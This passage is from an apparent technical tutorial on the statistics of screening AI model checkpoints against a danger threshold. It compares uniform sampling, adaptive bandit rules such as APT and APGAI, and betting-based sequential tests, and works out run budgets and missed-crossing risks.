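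A developer should treat 268 and 2,630 as minimums and budget for more. Both are averages, and a method can approach the ideal allocation only by learning the true rates along the way. Kaufmann and colleagues designed a rule, Murphy Sampling, that approaches the ideal allocation whether or not there is a crossing, but they also found that at moderate values of δ the lower bound leaves out a substantial number of the runs needed in practice. Fixing the number of runs in advance requires still more. The plan of 500 runs per checkpoint, which has about a 96% chance of clearing case B with the exact bound, uses 10,000 runs, nearly four times the minimum of 2,630. Part of the difference is that a preset plan has to allow for bad luck on any of the twenty checkpoints, whereas a sequential test can stop early on those that perform as expected.

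The developer does not know the true averages, so it must plan with guesses, perhaps from older checkpoints or a small pilot test. If a guess is wrong, the developer may budget for too many runs or run out while still undecided, but the eventual clearance is no less reliable, provided the final test is valid for all possible averages. Since the same list of 20 could take 268 runs or 2,630, it makes sense to calculate the budget for several plausible patterns of averages before setting it.

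### Cost and the gap

The number of runs needed rises quickly as a checkpoint gets closer to the threshold. Pinsker's inequality gives d(μ, θ) ≥ 2Δ², so the minimum number of runs for one checkpoint is at most kl(δ, 1 − δ)/(2Δ²). When the threshold is 0.5, this bound is close to the exact minimum, and halving the gap Δ roughly quadruples the number of runs needed.

| Gap below θ = 0.5 | Minimum for one checkpoint | Minimum for 20 equal checkpoints |
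|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 7 | 144 |
| 0.2 | 32 | 640 |
| 0.1 | 132 | 2,630 |
| 0.05 | 529 | 10,600 |
| 0.01 | 13,250 | 265,000 |

The inverse-square formula can greatly overestimate the runs needed when pass rates are near zero, because scores vary much less there. If θ = 0.01 and a checkpoint never passes, the gap is 0.01 and the formula gives 13,250 runs, but the actual minimum is about 264. The minimum rises to about 1,700 if the true pass rate is 0.005. For thresholds like these, a developer should calculate d directly.

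Lowering δ requires far fewer extra runs than narrowing the gap. The minimum number of runs is proportional to kl(δ, 1 − δ), which rises from 2.65 at δ = 0.05 to 4.50 at δ = 0.01 and 6.89 at δ = 0.001. Making the error fifty times rarer takes only 2.6 times as many runs.

Tabata and colleagues' simulations show the same contrast. They used 100 arms with averages spread between zero and roughly the middle of the margin. With δ = 0.01 and a margin from 0.4 to 0.6, their method stopped after an average of about 5,900 runs. With a margin from 0.49 to 0.51, it needed about 134,000. Reducing δ to 0.001 added about a third to the first figure and 15% to the second. Making the margin ten times narrower multiplied the number of runs by about 23 rather than 100, because most of the arms were well below the threshold and still took few runs to rule out.

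### When the plan costs too much

Suppose the developer has a budget of 1,000 runs. Case A might be feasible with a good adaptive rule. Case B is not feasible with any valid method, because its floor is 2,630 runs. An equal split would give each checkpoint 50 runs, which even under ideal conditions is enough only for checkpoints with averages below about 0.34.

One response is to accept a wider margin below θ and plan to clear only the checkpoints below that margin. Planning for gaps of 0.2 or more requires at least 640 runs for 20 checkpoints, compared with 2,630 for gaps of 0.1. The wider margin leads to more false alarms and undecided results. In case B, all twenty checkpoints would fall inside it, and the developer would probably clear none of them.

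Doubling δ from 0.05 to 0.10 reduces the minimum number of runs by about a third, but case B still needs around 1,750, and the permitted risk of a missed crossing doubles. It is usually better to keep δ fixed and accept a higher chance of ending undecided. If the developer accepts an 80% chance of clearing a harmless list, instead of 95%, the evidence required falls from 2.65 units to 1.91. This reduces the number of runs by about 28% without increasing the risk of a missed crossing.

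Removing candidates helps most when the checkpoints are all similar. In case B, halving the list halves the number of runs. In case A, removing ten of the weak checkpoints saves only about 72 of the 268 runs, because the checkpoint close to the threshold needs the most runs. Any removal must still happen before testing and for a reason unrelated to the scores, such as the developer having permanently deleted the checkpoint.

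The developer can also look for a test that separates dangerous checkpoints from harmless ones more sharply. Kaur points out that a harm rate depends on the elicitation and the scoring rule as well as on the model. In one of Kaur's examples, a red-teaming procedure succeeds 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against a safe one. A single failure of that procedure is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts from a test on which the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%. If better elicitation raised the success rate against a checkpoint at the danger threshold from 1% to 50%, the number of clean runs required would fall from 299 to 5. This helps only if the procedure still fails against harmless checkpoints, since a procedure that succeeds equally often against safe and dangerous models provides no evidence either way. The developer would also have to set a new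 θ for the new test and justify it before looking at the results.

If runs were cheaper, the developer could afford more of them, but it would still need the same number. If it still can't afford enough runs after all these adjustments, it knows before testing begins that it should not expect a clearance, and it can decide then what precautions an undecided result will require.

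## Spending a fixed budget: uniform sampling compared with adaptive rules

Suppose the developer uses 1,000 runs to test its 20 checkpoints. It needs a *sampling rule*, which picks the next checkpoint to run, and an *answer rule*, which names a checkpoint or returns "none" when the budget ends. The sampling rule determines which checkpoints get enough runs to show that they cross the danger threshold, but an answer of "none" is still only a best guess.

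Most papers on these rules report one error probability per list. On a list without a crossing, that probability covers only false alarms, so a low value is no evidence that the method rarely misses crossings.

### Equal shares

Uniform sampling gives each checkpoint 50 of the 1,000 runs. Jourdan and Réda's baseline version then returns the checkpoint with the highest observed average, if that average is above θ.

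For pass/fail scores, the binomial distribution gives the error rates. In case A, the checkpoint at 0.4 has about a 5.7% chance of passing more than 25 of its 50 runs, which causes a false alarm. In case B, all twenty checkpoints have that chance, so about 69% of screens produce at least one false alarm. In case C, the method returns a harmless checkpoint about 2% of the time and "none" about 0.08% of the time.

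With this budget, uniform sampling raises many false alarms but misses few crossings. A checkpoint's results, even bad ones, never reduce the number of runs it gets.

### Testing the doubtful checkpoints most: APT

Locatelli, Gutzeit and Carpentier (2016), in *An optimal algorithm for the Thresholding Bandit Problem*, designed an adaptive rule for thresholding. Their rule, APT (Anytime Parameter-free Thresholding), begins with one run of each checkpoint. Before every later run, it calculates for each checkpoint i

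Bᵢ = √Nᵢ × (|μ̂ᵢ − θ| + ε),

where Nᵢ is the number of runs so far, μ̂ᵢ is the observed average and ε is an optional tolerance for checkpoints very close to the threshold. APT runs the checkpoint with the smallest B. When the budget ends, it sorts the checkpoints by whether their observed averages reach θ.

The formula comes from the best way to divide the budget if the gaps were known. That division keeps Nᵢ × Δᵢ² the same for every checkpoint, which makes them about equally likely to be misclassified. A checkpoint with half the gap therefore gets four times the runs. With 1,000 runs in case A, the checkpoint at 0.4 gets about 457 runs and each of the others gets 29. In case C, each harmless checkpoint gets about 52 runs and the dangerous one gets only 13, because it is the easiest to classify.

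Locatelli and colleagues prove that APT's error is at most

exp( −T/(64R²H) + 2 ln((ln T + 1)K) ).

Here H is the sum of 1/Δᵢ² over all checkpoints (with ε = 0), and R measures the noise in a single run. For pass/fail scores, R can be set to ½. They also prove a lower bound for normally distributed scores. Even a method that knew every gap, but not which side of the threshold each checkpoint was on, would have an error of at least about exp(−3T/H) on at least one list, ignoring slower-changing terms. APT is optimal in the sense that both bounds depend on T/H, but the constants in the exponents differ by a factor of 192. In case A, the upper bound falls to 5% only after about 49,000 runs.

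The tolerance ε is hard to set. Tao, Blanco and colleagues (2019) point out in *Thresholding Bandit with Optimal Aggregate Regret* that a large ε stops one very doubtful checkpoint from using up a small budget, but also denies such checkpoints the runs they need when the budget is ample. Their rule has no ε and is designed to minimise the expected number of misclassified checkpoints. They prove that uniform sampling can need a budget on the order of K times larger to do equally well on that measure. This makes a strong case for adaptive sampling when the goal is to sort a list, but a safety screen has a different goal, for which adaptive sampling loses part of its advantage.

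### Discarding the weakest checkpoints

Two older methods were built to find the best arm. In each phase, *Successive Rejects* brings every remaining checkpoint up to the same number of runs, then discards the one with the lowest average. With 20 checkpoints and 1,000 runs, every checkpoint gets 16 runs before the first rejection, and the last two end with 159 each.

*Sequential Halving* discards about half of the remaining checkpoints after each round. It divides the 1,000 runs among five rounds of about 200. In the first round, all twenty checkpoints get 10 runs each. The best ten then get 20 each, the best five 40 each, the best three 66 each and the last two 100 each.

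Jourdan and Réda adapt either method to a threshold by comparing the sole survivor's average with θ. The method names the survivor if its average is above θ and otherwise returns "none". This greatly reduces false alarms. In case B, Successive Rejects can raise a false alarm only if a checkpoint's average is above 0.5 after 159 runs. The chance of this happening for any of the twenty checkpoints is at most about 12%, compared with a 69% chance of a false alarm under uniform sampling.

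However, the answer "none" now depends on one surviving checkpoint and on the assumption that Sequential Halving eliminated no stronger checkpoint earlier. A checkpoint at 0.7 passes four or fewer of its first ten runs about 5% of the time. A typical checkpoint at 0.4 also passes four, so in case C, Sequential Halving could discard the dangerous checkpoint in the first round and never run it again, however much budget remained.

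Both methods also require T in advance, because T sets the length of the phases. The *doubling trick* removes this requirement. The developer runs the whole method with a small budget, then again with twice as much, and so on, always keeping the answer from the last completed attempt. Suppose the attempts have budgets of 100, 200, 400 and 800 runs. The third ends after 700 runs in total and the fourth after 1,500. A developer who stops at 1,499 has an answer based on only 400 runs, little more than a quarter of the total. The proved error rates worsen by a factor of four for the same reason.

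### APGAI's two modes

Jourdan and Réda designed APGAI for good-arm identification itself. It needs neither a budget nor an error level as input. After one run of each checkpoint, it calculates an *index* for each one:

√Nᵢ × (μ̂ᵢ − θ).

The index is negative for a checkpoint that appears safe and positive for one that appears dangerous, and it moves further from zero as evidence accumulates. APGAI always runs the checkpoint with the highest index. This simple rule produces two modes:

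- If every observed average is at or below θ, the current answer is "none". The highest index belongs to the checkpoint with the least evidence against a crossing, so APGAI tests that one.
- If any observed average is above θ, APGAI names the checkpoint with the most evidence for a crossing and keeps running it to confirm or overturn the alarm.

APT uses only the size of the distance from θ, whereas APGAI also uses its sign. In case A, the two rules divide the runs in about the same way, and with 457 runs for the checkpoint at 0.4, the chance that its observed average exceeds 0.5 is below one in 100,000. In case C, unlike APT, APGAI tends to stay with the checkpoint at 0.7 once that checkpoint has the highest index, so most of the remaining budget goes towards confirming the alarm.

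This rule tends to correct false alarms. When a harmless checkpoint scores high by chance, it gets more runs, and those runs bring its average back down. But a dangerous checkpoint that scores low by chance gets fewer runs because its index is low, so its average has fewer chances to recover.

### The proved error rates

For a large budget of T runs, the error of each method shrinks at least as fast as exp(−T/C), apart from terms that change more slowly. Every C additional runs divide this bound by about 2.7, so a smaller C is better. The preprint by Jourdan and Réda gives the following values of C for scores with a noise level of 1.

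| Method | C if none crosses | C if some checkpoint crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 2K/Δ²min | 4K/Δ²max |
| Successive Rejects or Sequential Halving, with doubling | 16 ln K/Δ²min | on the order of ln K/Δ̃² |
| APGAI | 18H | 4H |
| Elimination method that knows H | 2H | 2H |

Δmin is the smallest gap on the list, and Δmax is the largest gap among the crossing checkpoints. The quantity 1/Δ̃² is the larger of 1/Δ² for the crossing checkpoint nearest the threshold and the maximum of i/(μ_max − μ₍ᵢ₎)², where μ₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th highest true average and i runs over the checkpoints below the top.

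Without doubling, the factor of 16 becomes 4. The last method in the table is only a benchmark, since a developer does not know H.

Pass/fail scores have a noise level of at most ½, which divides every C by four. The three cases then give these values.

| Method | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Successive Rejects or Sequential Halving, budget known | 300 | 300 | 166 × an unstated constant |
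| The same with doubling | 1,200 | 1,200 | 166 × an unstated constant |
| APGAI | 984 | 9,000 | 1,925 |
| Elimination method that knows H | 109 | 1,000 | 963 |

APGAI's guarantee is barely better than uniform sampling's in case A and nine times worse in case B. On a list without a crossing, its bound is better only if K/Δ²min is more than 9H, which requires one checkpoint to be much closer to the threshold than the rest. In case A, K/Δ²min is 2,000 and 9H is 1,969.

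The preprint's abstract nonetheless stated that adaptive strategies "are more efficient" than uniform sampling at detecting the absence of good arms. Jourdan and Réda published the paper in 2026 with a third author, Andrée Delahaye-Duriez, and the abstract now states that, "in several diverse instances", adaptive strategies "can be more efficient". An expanded version of the proofs keeps the factors of 18 and 4, so only the weaker wording is correct.

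These values all come from upper bounds on error, so a larger C may reflect a looser proof rather than a worse method. The true C is easy to calculate for uniform sampling. It is about 980 in case A, close to the bound of 1,000, and about 229 in case C, less than half the bound for that case. Nobody has an equally exact figure for APGAI, so the table cannot show which method makes fewer errors.

APGAI and APT are called "anytime" methods because their bounds hold at any time, provided the developer chooses that time without looking at the scores. For example, a developer can plan to read off the answer after 1,000 runs and later extend the test to 2,000 if more money becomes available. If it wants to use the results to decide when to stop, it needs a separate stopping rule, which Jourdan and Réda also supply.

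### Why no rule beats uniform sampling everywhere

A better proof would improve the guarantee for APGAI, but Degenne shows that no method for the existence question can perform well on every list of checkpoints. The result also applies to methods that have to name the checkpoint, since they also answer the existence question.

Degenne compares each method with an *oracle*, a strategy that is given the true averages in advance and splits the budget in the fixed proportions that make the error shrink fastest. Goldberger, in *Fundamental Limitations of Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification*, describes such an oracle as a common benchmark in the related problem of finding the best arm. The oracle can use the true averages only to choose where to sample, and must answer from the data like any other method. Degenne's *difficulty ratio* is a method's C divided by the oracle's C on the same list.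 A ratio of 5 means that the method needs about five times as many runs as the oracle to reach the same very small error.

Uniform sampling has a ratio of at most K on any list. It gives each checkpoint 1/K of the budget, and the oracle can give a checkpoint at most the whole budget, so uniform sampling with K times the oracle's budget gives each checkpoint at least as many runs as the oracle did. By the same reasoning, if the shares are unequal but fixed in advance, the ratio is at most 1/w, where w is the smallest share. A developer that suspects the last five of its 20 checkpoints and gives them double shares raises the limit on its ratio from 20 to 25, because each of the other fifteen then gets only 1/25 of the runs.

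Degenne's Theorem 6 proves that no method, adaptive or not, can guarantee a ratio below K on every list. The proof starts with a list of K identical harmless checkpoints, each with true average m. Any reasonable method eventually answers "none" on this list. Because the method splits T runs among K checkpoints, at least one checkpoint, j, gets no more than T/K runs on average.

If a dangerous checkpoint with true average ℓ replaces checkpoint j, only runs on j can reveal the change. If those runs look like a harmless checkpoint's results, the method will behave as it did on the original list, giving j about T/K runs and answering "none". The chance of this is roughly exp(−(T/K) × d(m, ℓ)), where d is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the previous section. The method therefore misses the crossing at least that often.

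The oracle knows where the dangerous checkpoint is and spends all T runs on it. It makes a mistake only if the observed average falls below θ, which has a chance of about exp(−T × d(θ, ℓ)). Dividing one constant by the other gives a ratio of at least

K × d(θ, ℓ)/d(m, ℓ).

As m rises towards θ, the fraction approaches 1 and the ratio approaches K. The worst case is therefore a single dangerous checkpoint, in a position the method has tested no more than average, among harmless ones just below the threshold. The proof shows that the unavoidable error is a missed crossing.

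Case C is a milder version of this list, with m = 0.4 and ℓ = 0.7. The oracle's C is about 11.5 and uniform sampling's is about 229, exactly 20 times as large. The formula gives a minimum ratio of only about 9 here, so a better method might need fewer than half as many runs as uniform sampling, wherever the dangerous checkpoint is. The theorem allows such gains on particular lists but rules out any method that achieves them on every list.

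The theorem also reflects the strength of the oracle more than any special merit in splitting the budget equally. On a list with one crossing, the oracle skips the search and ignores nineteen checkpoints. In thresholding, even an oracle would have to test every checkpoint, so its advantage is smaller, and APT comes within a constant factor of the best possible rate.

Finding the best arm is also an easier fixed-budget problem than screening against a threshold. Degenne notes that Successive Rejects stays within a factor on the order of log K of the oracle for normally distributed scores. Balagopalan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification*, report that finding the best arm is no harder with a preset budget than with a preset error level, up to logarithmic factors. A developer should not apply this result to screening. With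 a preset error level, a method misled by an early streak can keep running until it recovers, and the extra runs barely affect the average number of runs when δ is very small. With a preset budget, the method can run out of runs before it recovers, and the rare screens where this happens account for the error rate.

Jourdan and Réda explain that a good strategy samples quite differently depending on whether a crossing exists, and that committing too early to one way of sampling leads to errors. They leave open whether one algorithm can have guarantees on all lists that are comparable to Degenne's limit.

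### How an unlucky first run hides a crossing

A single run can cause the problem. In case C, the checkpoint at 0.7 has a 30% chance of scoring 0 on its first run. If it does, its APGAI index is √1 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.5. A harmless checkpoint whose results match its true average of 0.4 has an index of −0.1 × √N, which takes 25 runs to fall to −0.5. APGAI always runs the checkpoint with the highest index, so it returns to the dangerous one only after about 25 runs on each of the other nineteen, or 475 in all. If the budget ends before then, the answer will probably be "none".

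If the dangerous checkpoint also fails its second run, its index drops to about −0.71, and the others need about 50 runs each before APGAI tries it a third time. After m failures in a row, the others need about 25m runs each before APGAI tries it again.

Real scores vary more than in this calculation. About eleven of the nineteen harmless checkpoints would fail their first run and tie with the dangerous one, and APGAI breaks ties at random. Others would reach −0.5 early through a bad streak. The wait is therefore often shorter than 475 runs, but it can still last hundreds.

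By the simplified arithmetic, a budget of 1,000 runs is enough for APGAI to return after one failure and just enough after two, but not after three straight failures, which have a 2.7% chance of happening. Scatter probably makes APGAI's true rate of missed crossings somewhat lower than 2.7%, but uniform sampling's rate is 0.08% for the same list and budget.

Uniform sampling still does better than APGAI in case C when the budget is larger. The dangerous checkpoint has a 0.3ᵐ chance of failing m times in a row, and those failures keep it hidden for about 476m runs, including its own. APGAI's error therefore cannot shrink faster than about exp(−T/395), while uniform sampling's shrinks like exp(−T/229). APGAI would eventually need about 1.7 times as many runs as uniform sampling to make errors equally rare. This comparison is based on the methods' actual behavior, so a tighter proof could not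 overturn it.

APGAI would return to the failed checkpoint sooner if the other nineteen were at 0.1, as in case A. Each would need only about two runs to reach an index of −0.5, so APGAI would be back at the failed checkpoint within about 40 runs. The risk of missing a crossing comes from having many harmless checkpoints near the threshold, because APGAI keeps testing them ahead of the one that looked weak at the start. Neighbouring checkpoints from one training run could easily form such a list.

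### More initial runs and forced exploration

The simplest remedy is to start with more than one run per checkpoint. Jourdan and Réda's error bound allows for any number of initial runs per checkpoint, n₀, and subtracts n₀K from the budget. With n₀ = 10, the developer in case C uses 200 of its 1,000 runs before APGAI takes over.

A single failure then matters much less. If the checkpoint at 0.7 passes four of its ten runs, it looks like a typical harmless checkpoint and is not delayed any more than the others. If it passes only three, its index is about −0.63, and APGAI returns to it when the others have had about 40 runs each, about 770 runs into the test. If it passes two or fewer, the budget would run out before APGAI returned to it, but the chance of this is only 0.16%. The remaining risk of a missed crossing is higher than 0.16%, because a checkpoint that APGAI returns to late may not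 get enough runs to recover, but the most likely cause of a missed crossing is gone.

Starting with ten runs on every checkpoint can have almost no effect on the final allocation. In case A, with a budget of 1,000 runs, APGAI would give even the weak checkpoints about 29 runs each, so doing ten of those first takes no runs away from the checkpoint at 0.4. With a budget of only 300, the initial runs would use two-thirds of the total, and the method would differ little from uniform sampling.

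*Forced exploration* spreads the protection over the whole test. The developer reserves part of the budget for whichever checkpoint has had the fewest runs and lets the index decide the rest. Tao and colleagues build a similar incentive into their thresholding rule, which runs the checkpoint with the smallest value of

α × Nᵢ × (μ̂ᵢ − θ)² + ½ ln Nᵢ.

The logarithm grows with the number of runs, so the rule favours checkpoints that have had few. With α = 1/20, a value for which the guarantee has been worked out, a checkpoint that fails its first run scores 0.0125, whereas any checkpoint with two runs scores at least 0.35. Every checkpoint therefore gets a second run before any gets a third. The rule is designed to sort the whole list, so a developer would borrow only the idea of the extra term.

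A guaranteed minimum has an effect that the developer can calculate. Suppose that every checkpoint gets at least n runs and that the method answers "none" only if all observed averages are at or below θ. If a checkpoint with true average μ crosses, the chance of missing it is at most

exp(−n × d(θ, μ)),

however the method spends the other runs. For a checkpoint at 0.7, the bound is about 11% with n = 25, 1.3% with n = 50 and 0.02% with n = 100. It says little about a checkpoint only just above θ, because d(θ, μ) is then close to zero.

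This formula also puts a limit on how far an adaptive rule can fall behind uniform sampling if the developer reserves half of the budget for equal shares. In that case, n is half of what uniform sampling would provide, so for large budgets the hybrid needs at most about twice as many runs to make missed crossings equally rare. The developer can allocate the other half by the index, which provides most of the benefit in a list like case A.

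Jourdan and Réda tested adding forced exploration to APGAI for a different reason. In their stopping-time experiments, APGAI occasionally took extremely long to stop when several good arms had different averages, and forced exploration fixed this.

### What the simulations found

Jourdan and Réda based one simulation on data from collaborators who had tested 18 protocols for giving stem cells to infants with encephalopathy of prematurity, a brain condition. The collaborators scored each protocol by how far it moved gene activity towards that of healthy samples, and a score above 0.5 counted as a significant benefit. The simulation treated each protocol as a pass/fail arm with its score as the success rate, setting negative scores to zero. It used budgets of up to 200 runs, or about 11 per protocol under uniform sampling, and repeated each test 1,000 times.

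APGAI found a good protocol more reliably than uniform sampling, Successive Rejects or Sequential Halving. It did as well as adaptive elimination methods and, unlike them, it can be stopped at any time. Successive Rejects and Sequential Halving were given the budget in advance in this test, so the doubling trick does not explain why they did worse.

Two other simulations used normally distributed scores, with 10,000 repetitions each. One had a threshold of 0.5 and ten arms, three with a mean of 0.55 and seven with a mean of 0.45. The other had a threshold of 0 and four arms with means of −0.1, −0.4, −0.5 and −0.6, so every arm was below the threshold. In both, APGAI made significantly fewer errors than uniform sampling. Uniform sampling did better than the doubling versions of Successive Rejects and Sequential Halving, even though Jourdan and Réda let Sequential Halving keep data that it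 would normally discard between rounds.

The proved rates do not predict these results. On the ten-arm list, every gap is 0.05, so APGAI and uniform sampling both have a C of 16,000. On the four-arm list, C is about 2,035 for APGAI and 800 for uniform sampling, so by that measure uniform sampling should win easily.

Much of the discrepancy on the four-arm list comes from the factor of 18. This constant is large because the proof has to cover every way APGAI might switch between its two modes. In practice, APGAI gave further tests to arms that wrongly appeared good, while uniform sampling could not react to them. The arm at −0.1 was also much closer to the threshold than the other three, as in case A, so APGAI could save runs.

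The lists with crossings were also favourable to APGAI because each had more than one good arm (the ten-arm list had three). APGAI needed to find only one, so it could still succeed if it neglected a good arm after an unlucky start. Jourdan and Réda report that APGAI also performed well in additional experiments that varied the number of good arms. But in their application, finding any treatment that works is enough, whereas the worrying case for a safety screen is a list with exactly one crossing and many near misses.

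The number of repetitions also matters, because a missed-crossing rate of 0.08%, like uniform sampling's in case C, would produce about one miss in 1,000 simulated screens and eight in 10,000. Differences this small between methods are easy to overlook in an experiment designed to compare much larger errors. A developer can simulate far more screens of its own list, since simulated scores require no runs of the model. The developer should place a single crossing at each position in turn, surround it with checkpoints just below θ, and count missed crossings separately from false alarms.

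## Stopping when the evidence is enough: sequential rules with a guaranteed error rate

Unlike a fixed-budget method, a fixed-confidence method keeps running until the scores support an answer at the chosen error rate δ, so an answer of "none" can clear the checkpoints. Ordinary confidence bounds don't stay valid when checked repeatedly during the run, so the method needs bounds that do.

### Why repeated looks break ordinary bounds

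Suppose a checkpoint's true success rate is exactly 0.5, the danger threshold. After any preset number of runs, the exact binomial bound has at most a 5% chance of clearing the checkpoint as harmless. But if a developer checks the bound after every run, the checkpoint has many chances to be cleared. For example, it would be cleared with no successes in five runs, one in eight, two in 11 or three in 13. The chance that it is cleared at some point is about 10% within 20 runs and 13% within 30.

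The risk keeps growing with more runs. The law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about how far random averages stray over time, implies that a developer with unlimited runs would be certain to clear this checkpoint by mistake, because its observed average would eventually fall low enough. The Hoeffding bound has the same defect, although its errors build up more slowly because it is wider.

One fix is to divide δ among all possible looks, with smaller shares for later looks. *Good Arm Identification via Bandit Feedback* does this by replacing δ with δ/(4KN²) once a checkpoint has had N runs. The resulting bounds are valid but wider than necessary, because successive looks use almost the same data and their errors largely coincide.

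### A betting test for one checkpoint

A less wasteful approach treats the test as a series of bets. The developer starts with a wealth of 1 and, before each run, bets a share b of it that the checkpoint will fail. A failure multiplies the wealth by 1 + b and a pass multiplies it by 1 − b. If the true rate is μ, the average multiplier is

1 + b(1 − 2μ).

At μ = 0.5 the game is fair, and at any higher rate the developer loses on average. A large gain is therefore evidence against the hypothesis that the checkpoint's rate is at least 0.5. With b = 0.5, one short sequence of results looks like this.

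| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Wealth | 1.50 | 2.25 | 3.38 | 1.69 | 2.53 | 3.80 | 5.70 | 8.54 | 12.81 | 19.22 | 28.83 |

The developer clears the checkpoint when its wealth reaches 1/δ, which is 20 for δ = 0.05. After ten runs, the developer has 19.22 and can do another run, which a test with a preset number of runs would not allow.

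The guarantee comes from *Ville's inequality*. If the developer's wealth starts at 1 and never goes below zero, and the game never favours the developer, the chance that its wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. Suppose δ is 0.05 and the developer quits as soon as it has 20. Its average final wealth cannot exceed 1, because no rule for quitting can make a fair or losing game profitable. Games that reach 20 end with at least 20 and the rest end with at least zero, so at most one game in twenty can reach 20.

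The wealth in this game is an example of an *e-process*, a running measure of evidence against a hypothesis. *Multi-Armed Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (Sandoval, Waudby-Smith and Jordan, 2026) defines an e-process as a non-negative quantity that, for each possible truth under the hypothesis, never exceeds the wealth from some game that starts at 1 or less and does not favour the player. The bounding game can differ from one possible truth to another, which matters for clearing a whole list.

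### How much to bet

The size of the bet affects how quickly the test finishes but not its error rate. For a checkpoint with true rate μ, the best constant bet is b = 1 − 2μ. The logarithm of the wealth then grows by d(μ, 0.5) per run on average, the same Kullback-Leibler divergence that appears in the lower bound on the number of runs. For the wealth to reach 20, its logarithm must grow by ln 20, or about 3.0, which takes roughly 149 runs at a true rate of 0.4 and 8 at 0.1. The lower bounds are 132 and 7.

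The developer doesn't know μ, so they may choose a bad bet. The bet of 0.5 in the table works well against a checkpoint at 0.1. Against one at 0.4, it loses money in the long run because the losses from passes outweigh the gains from failures, and the test would probably never clear that checkpoint.

The most aggressive bet stakes all the wealth on every run. At θ = 0.5, wealth doubles with each failure and reaches 32 after five, which matches the earlier minimum of five clean runs. With the multiplier adjusted for θ = 0.01, the same bet also gives the minimum of 299 clean runs. However, a single pass reduces the wealth to zero, after which the test can never clear the checkpoint.

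A safer approach is to divide the initial wealth among several accounts with different bets and add up their balances. The total is still an e-process. With equal accounts at b = 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, clearing a checkpoint takes an average of about 200 runs if its rate is 0.4 and about 12 if its rate is 0.1. These accounts happen to include the ideal bets for both rates, but spreading the wealth evenly over every b from 0 to 1 gives similar results without having to guess those bets.

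A *time-uniform* confidence bound applies the same idea to every possible success rate at once. The developer runs a separate betting test against each rate and keeps the rates that no test has yet rejected. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true rate is never rejected, so the highest remaining rate is a valid upper bound after every run. Kaufmann and colleagues prove a bound of this kind by combining many such tests. Their version rejects a rate μ only when the evidence against it, N × d(μ̂, μ), exceeds a constant plus 3 ln(1 + ln N). The second term allows for checking the results after every run, and it rises only from about 5.2 at 100 runs to 7.0 at 10,000.

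### The Box stopping rule

To screen the whole list, Kaufmann and colleagues give each checkpoint a time-uniform lower and upper bound. The test ends in one of two ways:

- The answer is "none" when every upper bound is below θ.
- The answer is an alarm when at least one lower bound is above θ.

They call this the *Box* rule because the separate intervals together form a box around the unknown averages. Jourdan and Réda derive the same rule from a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how well the data fit averages on either side of the threshold. In betting terms, the developer keeps two accounts for each checkpoint, one for bets on failures and one for bets on passes. The developer clears a checkpoint when its failure account reaches 1/δ and raises an alarm when its pass account reaches K/δ. For 20 checkpoints and δ = 0.05, those targets are 20 and 400. The alarm target is higher because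 only false alarms need a correction for the number of checkpoints.

The guarantee against a missed crossing holds under any sampling rule. Suppose checkpoint j crosses, and imagine its scores written in advance on a stack of cards. The sampling rule determines when the next card is turned over, but not what is written on it. The betting account for j therefore goes through the same sequence of values under every rule, although one rule may get further through the stack than another. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the account reaches 20 anywhere in the stack is at most 5%. An answer of "none" requires the account to reach 20, so the chance of missing the crossing is also at most 5%.

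The developer can therefore switch sampling rules halfway through, favour checkpoints that look suspicious, or stop early because money has run out. If it stops before either condition is met, the answer is "undecided" and the guarantee still holds. This assumes that the developer cannot see a run's score before choosing it, and that each new score is an independent draw with the same true average.

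### Why separate tests do about as well as a bandit

The stack of cards also shows what a clearance costs. A checkpoint's clearing test ends after a certain number of its own cards, and that number does not depend on when the developer turned them over. If the developer drops each checkpoint as soon as it clears, and no false alarm interrupts the screen, then

total runs = τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τ_K,

where τᵢ is the number of runs that checkpoint i needs by itself. Testing the checkpoints one after another, in rotation or in an order chosen by a sophisticated bandit algorithm gives exactly the same total.

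In case A, the checkpoint at 0.4 takes about 200 runs and the other nineteen take about 12 each, for a total of roughly 430. This would nearly always fit within the previous section's budget of 1,000 runs, and it would end with a clearance instead of a best guess. The lower bound for any method is 268 runs, and most of the gap between 268 and 430 comes from not knowing the right bets in advance. Strict uniform sampling, which never drops a checkpoint, would need about 4,000 runs.

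Dropping checkpoints also helps in case B, even though all twenty have the same true rate. If each checkpoint is dropped when its own test finishes, the twenty tests need about 4,000 runs in total. Their lengths vary by chance, and the slowest of the twenty typically takes more than twice the average. Without dropping, all twenty would have to continue until the slowest finished, which would take roughly 10,000 runs in total. The earlier result that uniform sampling is ideal in case B concerns the average number of runs per checkpoint, and does not mean that every checkpoint should stop at the same time.

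An experiment in *Good Arm Identification via Bandit Feedback* shows that the order in which arms are run has little effect on the total number of runs. It used ten pass/fail arms with averages between 0.1 and 0.9, a threshold of 0.5 and δ = 0.05, and repeated each test 1,000 times. Three sampling rules used the same confidence bounds and had to classify every arm as above or below the threshold. HDoC, the method the paper introduces, finished after an average of 10,264 runs, compared with 10,258 for a rule that always runs the arm with the highest upper bound and 10,243 for a version of APT. The order had a much larger effect on how soon the first good arm was identified, which took HDoC 114 runs, the upper-bound rule 134 and the APT version 6,068. The paper also proves that its bound on the time to finish is the same for all three rules.

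The testing order therefore matters when one of the checkpoints is dangerous. In case C, an alarm about the checkpoint at 0.7 takes about 90 runs on that checkpoint. If the developer settles one checkpoint at a time, the alarm comes after about 90 runs in total when the dangerous checkpoint is first on the list and about 3,900 when it is last. Testing in rotation takes about 1,700 runs in total, wherever the dangerous checkpoint is on the list. A rule that shifts runs towards the checkpoints that look most dangerous can do better. If no checkpoint crosses the threshold, such a rule needs no extra runs, provided that it never returns to a cleared checkpoint.

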